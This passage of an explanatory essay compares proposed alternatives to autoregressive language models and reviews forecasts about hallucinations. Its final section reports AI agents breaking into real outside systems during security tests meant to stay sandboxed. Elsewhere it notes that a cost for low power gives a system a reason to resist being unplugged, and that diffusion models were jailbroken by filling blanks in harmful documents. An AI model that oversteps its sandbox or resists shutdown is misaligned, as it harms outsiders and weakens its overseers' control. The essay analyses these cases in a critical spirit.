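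## Systems proposed as replacements

A list of 50 approved replies is safe because ordinary software enforces it. LeCun wants similar protection for systems that can do far more than pick from a list. In his design, called objective-driven AI, the system predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it against a set of objectives, and takes the action with the best total score. Some of these are guardrail objectives, which nothing can alter. LeCun writes in his Harvard slides that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction".

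### Planning with a world model

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the parts. A perception module turns what the system observes, $x$, into a list of numbers that represents the state of the world, $s_0 = \text{Enc}(x)$. A world model predicts the state that would follow an action $a_t$, and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. The system then looks for the series of actions with the lowest total cost:

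$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\; C_{\text{task}}(s_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1}=\text{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost applies to every state along the way, so a plan scores badly if it does harm before reaching a good result. When all the functions are smooth, the system can improve a plan by small adjustments, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. It can choose among separate options with a tree search like those in chess programs. It carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result, and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it since the 1950s, but LeCun's version learns the world model and part of the cost from data.

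Two details of the 2022 paper weaken the promise of safety by construction. The first concerns the weights. The cost of a state is the sum

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

where the intrinsic costs $IC_i$ are fixed and the trainable costs $TC_j$ learn to predict future intrinsic costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that these must never change, to prevent a drift towards bad behavior. But another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task, and a fixed penalty for insults does nothing if its weight is zero. A guardrail therefore needs a fixed weight too.

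The system also has a fast mode for routine actions, because planning is slow. A network trained to imitate earlier plans picks an action without using the world model or the costs. The guardrails can then influence the action only through training, as with an LLM.

### A harmful action that looks safe

Suppose a customer with only €600 in their current account asks a bank's assistant to pay €900 in rent today. The assistant considers three actions, and its guardrail adds 100 points to any outcome in which the customer has to pay a penalty.

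| Action | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now and use the overdraft | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move €300 from savings, then pay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Ask the customer what to do | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The savings are in a fixed-term account that charges for early withdrawals. The world model was trained mostly on ordinary savings accounts and predicts no charge, so the assistant moves the money. The guardrail is correct and nobody has tampered with it, but it can only check the state that the world model predicts.

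The size of the penalty also matters. If it were 3 points and the world model's prediction about the savings account were correct, the totals would be 3, 4 and 5, and the assistant would choose a plan that it predicted would use the overdraft. A rule that must never be broken has to be a strict limit on the search, not one penalty among several.

Considering more actions can make the problem worse. Suppose the world model fails to predict the harm in 1% of harmful actions, and that every harmful action would be better for the task than the safe one if its harm were ignored. If the system considers 10 harmful actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is about 10%. If it considers 100, the chance is about 63%. The search picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to select actions whose harm the world model missed.

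LeCun proposes having the world model predict several possible outcomes and planning for either the average or the worst. If the model gives the withdrawal charge a 3% chance, the average cost of using the savings is 1 + 3 = 4, and the assistant still uses them instead of asking. If it plans for the worst case, the cost is 101 and it asks. This works only if the charge is among the outcomes the model predicts. An assistant that considered every conceivable outcome would ask about nearly everything, because almost any payment could go wrong. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems.

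Predicted states also feed into later predictions, so errors can compound in a plan as they can in a text. Suppose each step adds one unit of error and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $T$ steps the total is

$$\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

With $L$ = 1.1, this is 16 units after 10 steps and 1,164 after 50. With $L$ = 0.9, it never exceeds 10. Observing the world after each action removes much of the accumulated error, which helps a robot moving a cup but is less useful when an action is hard to reverse, such as a bank sending money.

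### Costs for truth and decency

Somebody also has to write the cost functions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that LeCun's paper leaves this technical problem unsolved. The forum post *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds with design changes that might help.

The paper has only a few phrases on decency. One suggests a low cost when the system perceives joy in people nearby and a high one when it perceives their pain. To build this, developers would have to turn "joy" into a function of the system's internal state. They could ask people to label recordings and train a network to predict the labels, but the search would favor whatever that network scores best. This might include situations unlike any that people had labeled, such as a room of people drugged until they smile. The trainable costs add a second source of error, since they may predict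 future joy wrongly in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes also objects to some of the paper's other drives, such as a cost for running low on power, which gives the system a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

A chatbot presents the same difficulty. If it minimizes the customer's predicted annoyance, it may answer "Are transfers free?" with a false yes. A penalty for falsehood would prevent this, but computing it requires the actual fee, so the system would again need the database and the verifier. A penalty for abuse would probably come from a toxicity classifier, and a search that minimizes the classifier's score would favor any abuse the classifier misses.

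LeCun thinks writing an objective is much simpler than programming a behavior, and more robust, because the system can find new ways to meet the objective when circumstances change. He told Newsweek that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. If that is right, such systems would be much easier to control than a model that sometimes ignores its instructions. But mistakes in the goals would also be more serious, and LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes how to learn cost functions from examples of behavior.

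The design seems most promising for rules that are easy to state in terms of outcomes, such as a ban on payments above €1,000 without approval. Banks can already enforce such a rule on an LLM agent through the payment software. A planner could help by anticipating the refusal and asking for approval first.

LeCun leaves the step of turning a planned answer into text to an autoregressive LLM. If the plan contains a fee of €6 and the LLM writes €8, the guardrail on the plan will not catch the mistake, so the bank would have to check the finished text too.

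### Energy-based models and JEPA

LeCun proposes a new kind of world model because he thinks prediction by probabilities works for text but fails for video. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain the alternative. An energy-based model gives every pair of an input $x$ and a possible output $y$ a number $F(x,y)$, called the energy, which is low when the two fit together. To use the model, a program searches for the $y$ with the lowest energy. A formula from physics converts energies to probabilities:

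$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\beta F(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{-\beta F(x,y')}}$$

This is the softmax that LLMs use, with the energy equal to minus the score and $\beta$ equal to 1 divided by the temperature. The sum in the denominator is infeasible to compute over every possible next frame of a video, so an energy-based model skips it and only compares energies. A driver, for example, can choose the best action without knowing the exact probability of every alternative.

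Skipping the calculation makes factuality harder to control. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that energies have arbitrary units and that uncertainty is harder to understand without probabilities. For example, a bank that wants its assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure can't apply that rule to an energy of 3.2 without first collecting marked answers and checking how often those with an energy of about 3.2 were right.

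A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is an energy-based model that compares summaries of its inputs. One network, the encoder, turns the present $x$ into a representation $s_x$, and another turns the future $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then tries to get from the first to the second, with help from a variable $z$ for whatever the present doesn't reveal:

$$F(x,y)=\min_z D\big(s_y,\ \text{Pred}(s_x,z)\big)$$

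Here $D$ is the distance between the predicted and actual representations. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, the encoder can keep the car's position and drop the unpredictable movement of each leaf. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares this with the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

If the encoders turn every video into the same list of numbers, the prediction is always perfect but the model has learned nothing, a failure called collapse. VICReg, one of the methods for preventing it, penalizes each number in the representation whose standard deviation across a batch of examples falls below 1. It also penalizes numbers that rise and fall together, so that each carries different information. Training must limit the information in $z$ as well, or the model could put the whole answer there.

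Dropping unpredictable detail makes sense for leaves, but facts can be unpredictable too. You can't predict a stranger's birthday from a sentence about them, or a €6 transfer fee from the design of a bank's website. Something would have to make a JEPA trained on text keep such details. A guardrail that reads only the representation can't penalize an error in something the encoder has left out.

### What JEPA systems have measured

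The best results so far are in robotics and video. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's JEPA for video, and V-JEPA 2-AC is a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC plans an action in about 16 seconds, while a comparable system that generates future frames pixel by pixel takes about four minutes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its 15-million-parameter model plans up to 48 times faster than much larger world models.

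*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared V-JEPA models with two other kinds of video encoder on simulated robot-arm tasks. It kept each encoder fixed and trained the same small predictor on top. With clean video, V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, succeeded in nearly every attempt, while the other encoders failed in most. The table shows the results with corrupted or partly covered video.

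| Encoder | What it learned to do | Successes in 180 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predict representations | 83 |
| VideoPrism | Mainly tell matching from non-matching examples | 12 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Reconstruct missing pixels | 1 |

On a task that the predictors had not trained on, the V-JEPA models kept about 90% of their usual success rate, while VideoPrism succeeded 5 times in 40 and VideoMAEv2 never did. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting representations works better than predicting pixels. But V-JEPA 2.1 failed in more than half of the attempts with degraded video, so its success is far from guaranteed.

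Other tests found JEPA world models more fragile. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a testing platform, most of the models tested planned much worse after even mild changes to details such as colors, shapes and backgrounds. In *Flow-JEPA* (2026), visual changes irrelevant to the task also disrupted planning with an autoregressive model, which predicted one state after another. Predicting the whole sequence of states together made the model more robust, so LeCun's complaint about LLMs may partly apply to the world models he proposed.

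A developer also can't rely on the usual measure of a world model's accuracy, its error in predicting the next state. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that a small error is a poor guide to how well a model plans over many steps. Both prediction and planning were much worse in situations that were rare in the training data. A guardrail would be least reliable in those situations because it depends on the model's predictions.

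Adapting a world model during use can help it cope with changes in its environment. When *AdaJEPA* (2026) changed how movement worked in a simulated maze, a fixed model failed to reach the goal, while one that kept learning from its observations recovered. The method normally updates parts of both the predictor and the encoder. This could cause problems for a guardrail that is a fixed cost function computed from the encoder's output, because the same numbers may come to represent something different. Developers would have to retest the guardrail after each adaptation or base it on measurements whose meaning doesn't change, such as an account balance.

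LLM-JEPA, which LeCun and two colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to language. It trains an LLM both to predict tokens and to predict the representation of one version of a text from another, such as a piece of code from its description in English. In tests that included writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, this worked better than ordinary training. The model still writes one token at a time, and better database queries are weak evidence that it would invent fewer facts or produce less toxic text.

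### What AMI Labs has produced

AMI Labs, where LeCun is executive chairman, is the main company trying to turn this research into products. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company among the backers, and says AMI Labs plans to release code openly. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product within three months as an ordinary startup might.

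LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had neither a product nor a research result of its own at the time. The closest thing to one was VL-JEPA, a model that describes images and video, which LeCun published in December 2025 with several engineers who later joined him. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual understanding. It also reportedly needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, because it turns its representation into text only when necessary. This saves computing power but doesn't show that the text is more truthful.

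In June, AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and still no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also describes two papers from LeCun's research circle, one with a formal proof about JEPA and one that found current world models brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's head of world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans (ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report). AMI Labs has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Its healthcare partner is Nabla, which LeBrun co-founded. Medical software would be a good test of LeCun's claims because false statements there are harmful and can be counted.

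### Text diffusion models

A more direct alternative to writing one token after another is to write the whole text at once and improve it in rounds. Diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, work this way. Developers corrupt an example in many small steps and train the model to reverse each one. For text, they usually do this by hiding tokens. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks, fills in the tokens it is most confident about, and repeats this until no blanks are left. Some versions can also erase a token and choose again.

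Diffusion language models should make the form of a text easier to control, because an operator can fix the length, the ending or a required phrase in advance and let the model fill in the rest. Diffusion-LM, a small model designed for this in 2022, did better than earlier steering methods on six kinds of control, including sentence length and grammatical structure.

Filling in several blanks at once can cause a new kind of error. Suppose half of a bank's accounts are basic, with a fee of €8, and half are premium, with a fee of €6. If a model fills both blanks in "The fee for a ___ account is ___" in the same round and chooses each separately, half of its sentences will give the wrong fee. Filling the second blank after the first can prevent this, but it is slower.

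Diffusion doesn't supply missing facts, so the statistical bound on rare facts still applies. A diffusion model can revise its text, which could help it correct mistakes it can detect, as written reasoning does for LLMs. In principle, the order in which a model generates text makes little difference to how easily it can be abused, but the added control may help attackers. In 2025, researchers got diffusion models to produce harmful text by supplying most of a document and leaving blanks at the crucial points.

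### Energy-based language models

An energy-based language model scores a complete answer instead of choosing each token separately. One practical version keeps an ordinary LLM and adds an energy $E$ for the whole text:

$$P(\text{text})\ \propto\ P_{\text{LLM}}(\text{text})\times e^{-E(\text{text})}$$

The program can sample many replies from the LLM and then choose among them with these weights. Suppose 2% of the LLM's replies are abusive, and the energy function gives abusive replies 5 points and all others 0. Each abusive reply then has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, so the share of abusive replies falls to about 0.014%. If the energy function mistakenly gives 0 points to one in five abusive replies, the share falls only to about 0.4%, and a larger penalty would hardly reduce it further. An infinite penalty would eliminate all replies that the function scores as abusive, much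 as an output filter does.

Scoring whole answers also removes one distortion of constrained decoding. Dawid and LeCun point out that adjusting probabilities separately at each step can favor the wrong answer. For the insurer's assistant, an energy function that ruled out whole answers in the wrong form would raise the share of "Covered" from 60% under the mask to 75%.

The effect on factuality depends on the information available to the energy function. If it is trained only on text, it will assign low energy to plausible falsehoods, such as an invented birthday. If it can query a fee database, it becomes a verifier.

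Many current products already work in a similar way. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which an LLM writes many candidates and a separate network picks the best. LeCun says these "are no longer pure LLMs". However, picking from finished candidates is less powerful than searching for the best possible answer, because if every candidate contains the wrong fee, the chosen answer will too.

### Scientist AI

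Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed a system in 2025 that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. He calls it Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available evidence, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{evidence})=\sum_{\text{theories}}P(\text{theory}\mid\text{evidence})\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{theory})$$

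Suppose a bank's fee schedule lists €5, but a recent customer email mentions €6. Scientist AI might assign a 60% probability to the theory that the schedule is current and 40% to the theory that it is out of date. It would then report a 60% chance that the fee is €5, and an assistant that required 90% confidence would say that it didn't know. An LLM could simply state that the fee is €5. Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, whereas LLMs learn to imitate such sentences in pretraining.

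This candidate aims most directly at factuality, but it is less controllable because it only estimates probabilities and won't write dialogue for a villain or book a flight. Bengio suggests that it could instead supervise an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that each action would cause harm and blocking any action whose probability exceeds a limit. The same method would work for abuse if the system estimated the probability that a reader would find a reply insulting.

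Somebody would still have to define harm and choose the limit. The estimates could also be wrong, because nobody can list every theory that fits the evidence and a neural network would have to approximate the sum. In the payment example, a supervisor with no information about fixed-term accounts would approve the withdrawal too. Bengio's 2025 paper was a research plan and did not test a finished system, so it can't show how well calibrated the probabilities would be.

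### Language models joined to symbolic rules

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or formal logic. The network handles language, and ordinary software draws the conclusions. For instance, an insurer could write a rule that it covers a leak if the leak was sudden, the customer reported it within 30 days, and the building was occupied. The LLM would extract these facts from the customer's message, and the software would apply the rule the same way every time.

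The software can't make a mistake in its reasoning if somebody has written the rule correctly, but the LLM can still misread the message. If a decision depends on five facts and the LLM gets each one right 99% of the time, all five are right in

$$0.99^5 = 95\%$$

of cases, assuming that the errors are independent. The insurer can improve on this by showing the customer the five facts and asking for corrections. That is much easier than asking the customer to check a page of legal reasoning.

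AlphaProof is the most successful example of the neurosymbolic approach. Lean checks its proofs, which directly tests their factuality. The approach also gives operators firm control over anything they can state as a rule, and they can change a rule without retraining the model.

It does much less to prevent abusive language. Software can enforce a list of approved sentences or forbid the assistant to mention a customer's religion, but no known set of rules can distinguish an insult from a quotation of one in every context. The part that writes freely would still need training and a classifier.

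## Gradual improvement or new ideas: the forecasts and the record

Nothing has yet replaced ordinary language models, so the best evidence on whether a replacement is needed is how these models have changed since 2023, when several prominent people made predictions about hallucinations.

### What people predicted

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was the most confident. Shortly before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, he said there was "quite a high chance" that human feedback could "address hallucinations completely", according to HackerNoon's *An interview with Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI*. He reasoned that pretraining already gives a model all the knowledge of the world it needs, so further training only has to teach it which outputs people will accept. He allowed that another form of training might work instead, and expected to find out "pretty soon".

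His premise was too strong, because feedback can't supply facts that are missing from the training text, such as a stranger's birthday. Feedback can teach the model to say "I don't know", which would also end hallucinations, but the model would then answer fewer questions.

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the problem of models making things up to be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two, when "we won't still talk about these". *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …* (O'Brien, 2023) reports his forecast and the opposite view of the linguist Emily Bender, who said, "This isn't fixable." Bender accepted that models might be right more often, but thought the remaining errors would tend to be obscure ones that readers are less likely to notice.

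Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, wrote the same month that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, offered to bet $25,000 against it. By Marcus's account, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time. The exchange appears in an essay by Crovitz, *AI gets accurate*, which predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. Crovitz had an interest in the outcome because he co-runs NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in a chatbot. In April 2024, Royle's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* reported another forecast that the problem could be solved within a year.

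In February 2023, LeCun wrote that human feedback would mitigate the problem but not fix it. That May he went further, predicting that in five years "no one in their right mind" would be using autoregressive LLMs, according to the listener's notes in *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*.

Marcus's prediction is the oldest. Since a 2001 book, he has argued that AI needs symbolic methods such as equations, explicit variables and computer code. He writes that neural networks learn well but generalize badly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn badly. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, copied on neonvagabond.xyz, he says that events have proved him right.

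### How the predictions turned out

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: feedback will probably end hallucinations completely | "Pretty soon" | Wrong so far, though training has helped |
| Altman: much better, and no longer a topic | Mid-2025 | Better, but still a topic |
| Suleyman: largely eliminated | 2025 | Wrong on hard questions, arguable on easy ones |
| LeCun: feedback will mitigate but not fix it | No date | Right so far |
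| LeCun: nobody sensible will use autoregressive LLMs | May 2028 | Open, but unlikely |
| Marcus: symbolic methods are indispensable | No date | Depends on what counts as symbolic |

Whether Suleyman's forecast came true depends on the questions used to test it. On the hard questions of AA-Omniscience, the leading model of November 2025 gave wrong answers about twice as often as his limit allowed. A year later, on the test's new version, Gemini 4 Carbon easily met the limit and Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly missed it. On everyday questions, models probably met it by his deadline. But an error rate of one answer in five would be too high for a bank to say that its assistant's hallucinations had been largely eliminated.

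Altman was right about the direction. But in September 2025, after the two years in his forecast had passed, OpenAI researchers published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Late that year, users of a play-money prediction market gave an 8% chance that hallucinations would be fixed by New Year (*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*).

LeCun's first forecast has held up best, but it was also the safest, because a single false answer shows the problem isn't fixed. He didn't predict how far feedback could reduce the error rate, which is what a builder needs to know. The same forecast fits the other two requirements, non-toxicity and controllability. Training makes abusive text rarer but doesn't eliminate it, and even GPT-5.5 fails about half the time when a prompt contains seven precise constraints. Nobody else in the table made a dated prediction about either requirement.

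His second forecast was bold and will probably turn out to be wrong. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports that he said in July 2025 that he used LLMs himself and that everybody else did too. The forecast could still come true on a technicality if people stop calling the systems they use autoregressive LLMs.

Bender's prediction about obscure errors also looks correct. Models do worst on facts that few pages mention, and in Forum AI's study, impressive citations were associated with more mistakes.

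Predictions about model size were less accurate on both sides. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now!" (quoted by Marcus in Fortune, 2025). But much of the later progress came from new kinds of training and from software around the model. By 2025 Marcus had declared in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling had "run out" and that models still didn't reason reliably. He ends the post by asking for investors in alternatives. If he expected progress to stall, he was wrong, because METR's 50% time horizon for the best models grew about fifteenfold in the year to February 2026.

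Sutskever has moved somewhat towards the critics. In November 2025 he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said an age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This was a smaller change than it sounds, because he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the existing approach would go very far but probably wasn't the final form of human-level AI (Patel).

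### What LeCun says now

LeCun has narrowed his claim. In the July 2025 interview he complained that reports of him calling LLMs a dead end were "a bit of a fake news", and said he had meant a dead end for anyone who wants human-level AI. Brown University reports that in a talk there in April 2026 he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". At best, he thought, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He had also given five years as the minimum in July 2025, so his earliest date had slipped by nine months.

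By June 2026 he allowed that better language models might be one way forward, but "kind of a slow way" (Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026)). In Seoul on 12 October he said that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He argued that its shortcomings show in robots that can't do what a 10-year-old can, and in the absence of cars that drive themselves everywhere.

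The concession on mathematics is new, since his slides of 2023 and 2024 still listed mathematics as a weakness of LLMs. He had already listed code generation among their uses in 2023. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks, and added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (note reproduced in Willison, 2026).

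Ease of checking may explain this success better than predictability does. Mathematics and code are the fields where a program can most easily check an answer and so supply the reward in training. Nobody could have predicted the solution to Knuth's problem from the words before it. If ease of checking is the reason, models should also improve quickly at other checkable work, such as filling in a tax form, however unpredictable the customer's situation.

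LeCun's statements on safety in 2026 vary in strength. According to a Taiwanese news report, 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he said in a mid-year interview that LLMs are inherently unsafe and can't become reliable. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. According to a Chinese account of the same event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), he said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model completely, because users can still find prompts that get around it. The two Seoul remarks are consistent if fine-tuning reduces dangerous answers without eliminating them, which is close to what he wrote about made-up answers in February 2023. His stronger statement in the interview is closer to his slide.

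LeCun also sees a permanent role for LLMs, the approach he criticizes. In the mid-year interview, he described a system in which an LLM handles language, code, mathematics and paperwork, a world model plans physical actions, and a third part enforces the guardrails. In that system, an assistant that answers questions about bank fees would rely mostly on the LLM. LeCun predicted in the same interview that the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone by early 2027. He was also complaining that summer that Silicon Valley was "LLM-pilled", which suggests that some people there still disagreed with him.

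### Whether the new methods count as new

In July 2025 LeCun named two things he thought LLMs fundamentally lack. One is the ability to think longer about harder questions. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so if it has to answer yes or no at once, a hard question gets no more than an easy one. He wants systems that search for an answer.

That description fits a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes $r$ tokens of working. If it has $N$ parameters, each token takes roughly $2N$ arithmetic operations, so a one-token answer takes about

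$$2N(r+1)$$

operations in total. With 100 billion parameters, an immediate "yes" takes about 200 billion operations, and a "yes" after 5,000 tokens of working takes about 5,000 times as many. LeCun's reply is that people do most of their thinking in their heads and need to write it down only for mathematics and perhaps coding. Those are the two fields in which he grants that LLMs excel, which suggests that written reasoning does work where it suits the problem. It suits most office work too, if not catching a falling cup.

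The other thing is contact with a reality richer than text, such as through video. Sutskever had argued in 2023 that images were useful but not necessary, since a model trained only on text still learns that purple is closer to blue than to red, just more slowly. He had also read LeCun's proposal for a new architecture and found its differences from existing methods "not very significant". Sutskever's answer seems good enough for the three requirements, because training on video wouldn't teach a model, for example, what a transfer costs today.

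Developers have meanwhile added four things to LLMs, but the models still write one token at a time. The table gives the best short argument for each reading.

| Addition | Why it is gradual improvement | Why it is a new method |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | The network and the way it writes stay the same | The model learns to pass checks instead of imitating people |
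| Search among many answers | An LLM writes every candidate | Something other than the LLM chooses |
| Tools | The model requests them in ordinary tokens | Other software does the calculation or finds the fact |
| Verifiers | They leave the model unchanged | They reject answers however probable the model found them |

DeepSeek's models are a good test case for the first row. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 and started from the same pretrained model, but only R1 could count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Both sides can cite this result as support, because R1 used new training on an existing architecture.

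The case for gradual improvement is strongest in programming. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying that in late 2025 models became "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". No single invention explains the jump, though the article also credits Claude Code, Anthropic's harness (the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results to it).

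In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus attributes Claude Code's improvement mostly to its harness. He describes its core as largely a big set of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, and concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Counting branches can't settle that. One would have to run an old and a new model with and without the harness. Suppose the results looked like this:

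| Tasks completed (invented figures) | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 75% |

The harness adds 40 points to the new model's score but only 10 to the old one's, so most of the gain appears only when the new model and the harness are combined. Marcus could therefore correctly say that the harness more than doubled the new model's score, and someone who believes in scaling could correctly say that switching to the new model more than doubled the score within the harness.

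Marcus also defines symbolic AI broadly enough to include any system that calls code, so an LLM with a calculator counts as neurosymbolic. By that definition his prediction has come true, but it is a weak claim, since nobody proposed to build products without ordinary software. Results so far count against a narrower version, that models can't reason well without symbolic help. AlphaProof needed Lean for its Olympiad proofs in 2024, but a year later models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language.

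LeCun's position has a similar problem. He has said that systems which search among an LLM's answers are no longer pure LLMs, and that whatever reaches human-level intelligence will no longer be called an LLM. But he also dismisses retrieval, tools and self-checking as additions that don't change how the model understands the world. He could therefore credit a success to new principles and blame a failure on the LLM inside, so no result would count against his position.

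In February 2023 he was more definite, writing that the better systems would not be autoregressive. Strictly speaking, that forecast is still open, because no system yet meets all three requirements reliably. But the systems that have come closest write one token at a time. So far, the new ideas that helped have been about how to train a model and what to put around it, and the order in which it writes has mattered much less than he expected.

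### Agents that left their tests

The strongest recent evidence for LeCun's doubts about control comes from several security incidents, though he doesn't blame the models for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to stay inside a sandbox.

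LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Forlini (2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*) reports that an OpenAI safety researcher made a related complaint that week about the divide between security experts and AI safety researchers.

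Anthropic accepts part of this. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judges their behavior misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

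The two accounts are compatible on what went wrong with the sandbox but differ on what the agents had been asked to do. The testers wanted an attack on a simulated target, although an instruction to break into a target, read literally, covers whatever the agent finds at that address. A human security tester who noticed signs of a real company's systems would be expected to stop and ask. The testers did not have control of the agents, if controllability means getting the result one asked for.

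LeCun's remedy is still the quickest one for tests. If 2% of test runs have a gap in the sandbox and the model exploits it in 10% of those, it harms outsiders in two of every thousand runs. Closing half the gaps would halve that harm without changing the model. This is less reassuring if the model looks for gaps itself, because a more capable model will find more of them.

The remedy also has limits in products. A bank's assistant can't answer emails or make payments without a connection to the outside world. The bank can restrict the assistant's permissions, but within those permissions the bank depends on the assistant to detect when the assumptions behind its instructions don't hold.

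LeCun makes much the same point about LLMs in general. At Brown he said it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences, and in the mid-year interview he mentioned coding agents that had deleted users' disks. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his having "zero concerns" about the incidents, unless he thinks better sandboxes will be enough until a safer design replaces LLMs.

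Such a design might not have prevented these cases. A planner that checks every action against a guardrail relies on its world model to predict harm. If its developers had told it that every target was simulated, and its world model had reflected that, it would have predicted no harm and carried on. It would have done better than Claude only if it had given more weight to the evidence that the targets were real.
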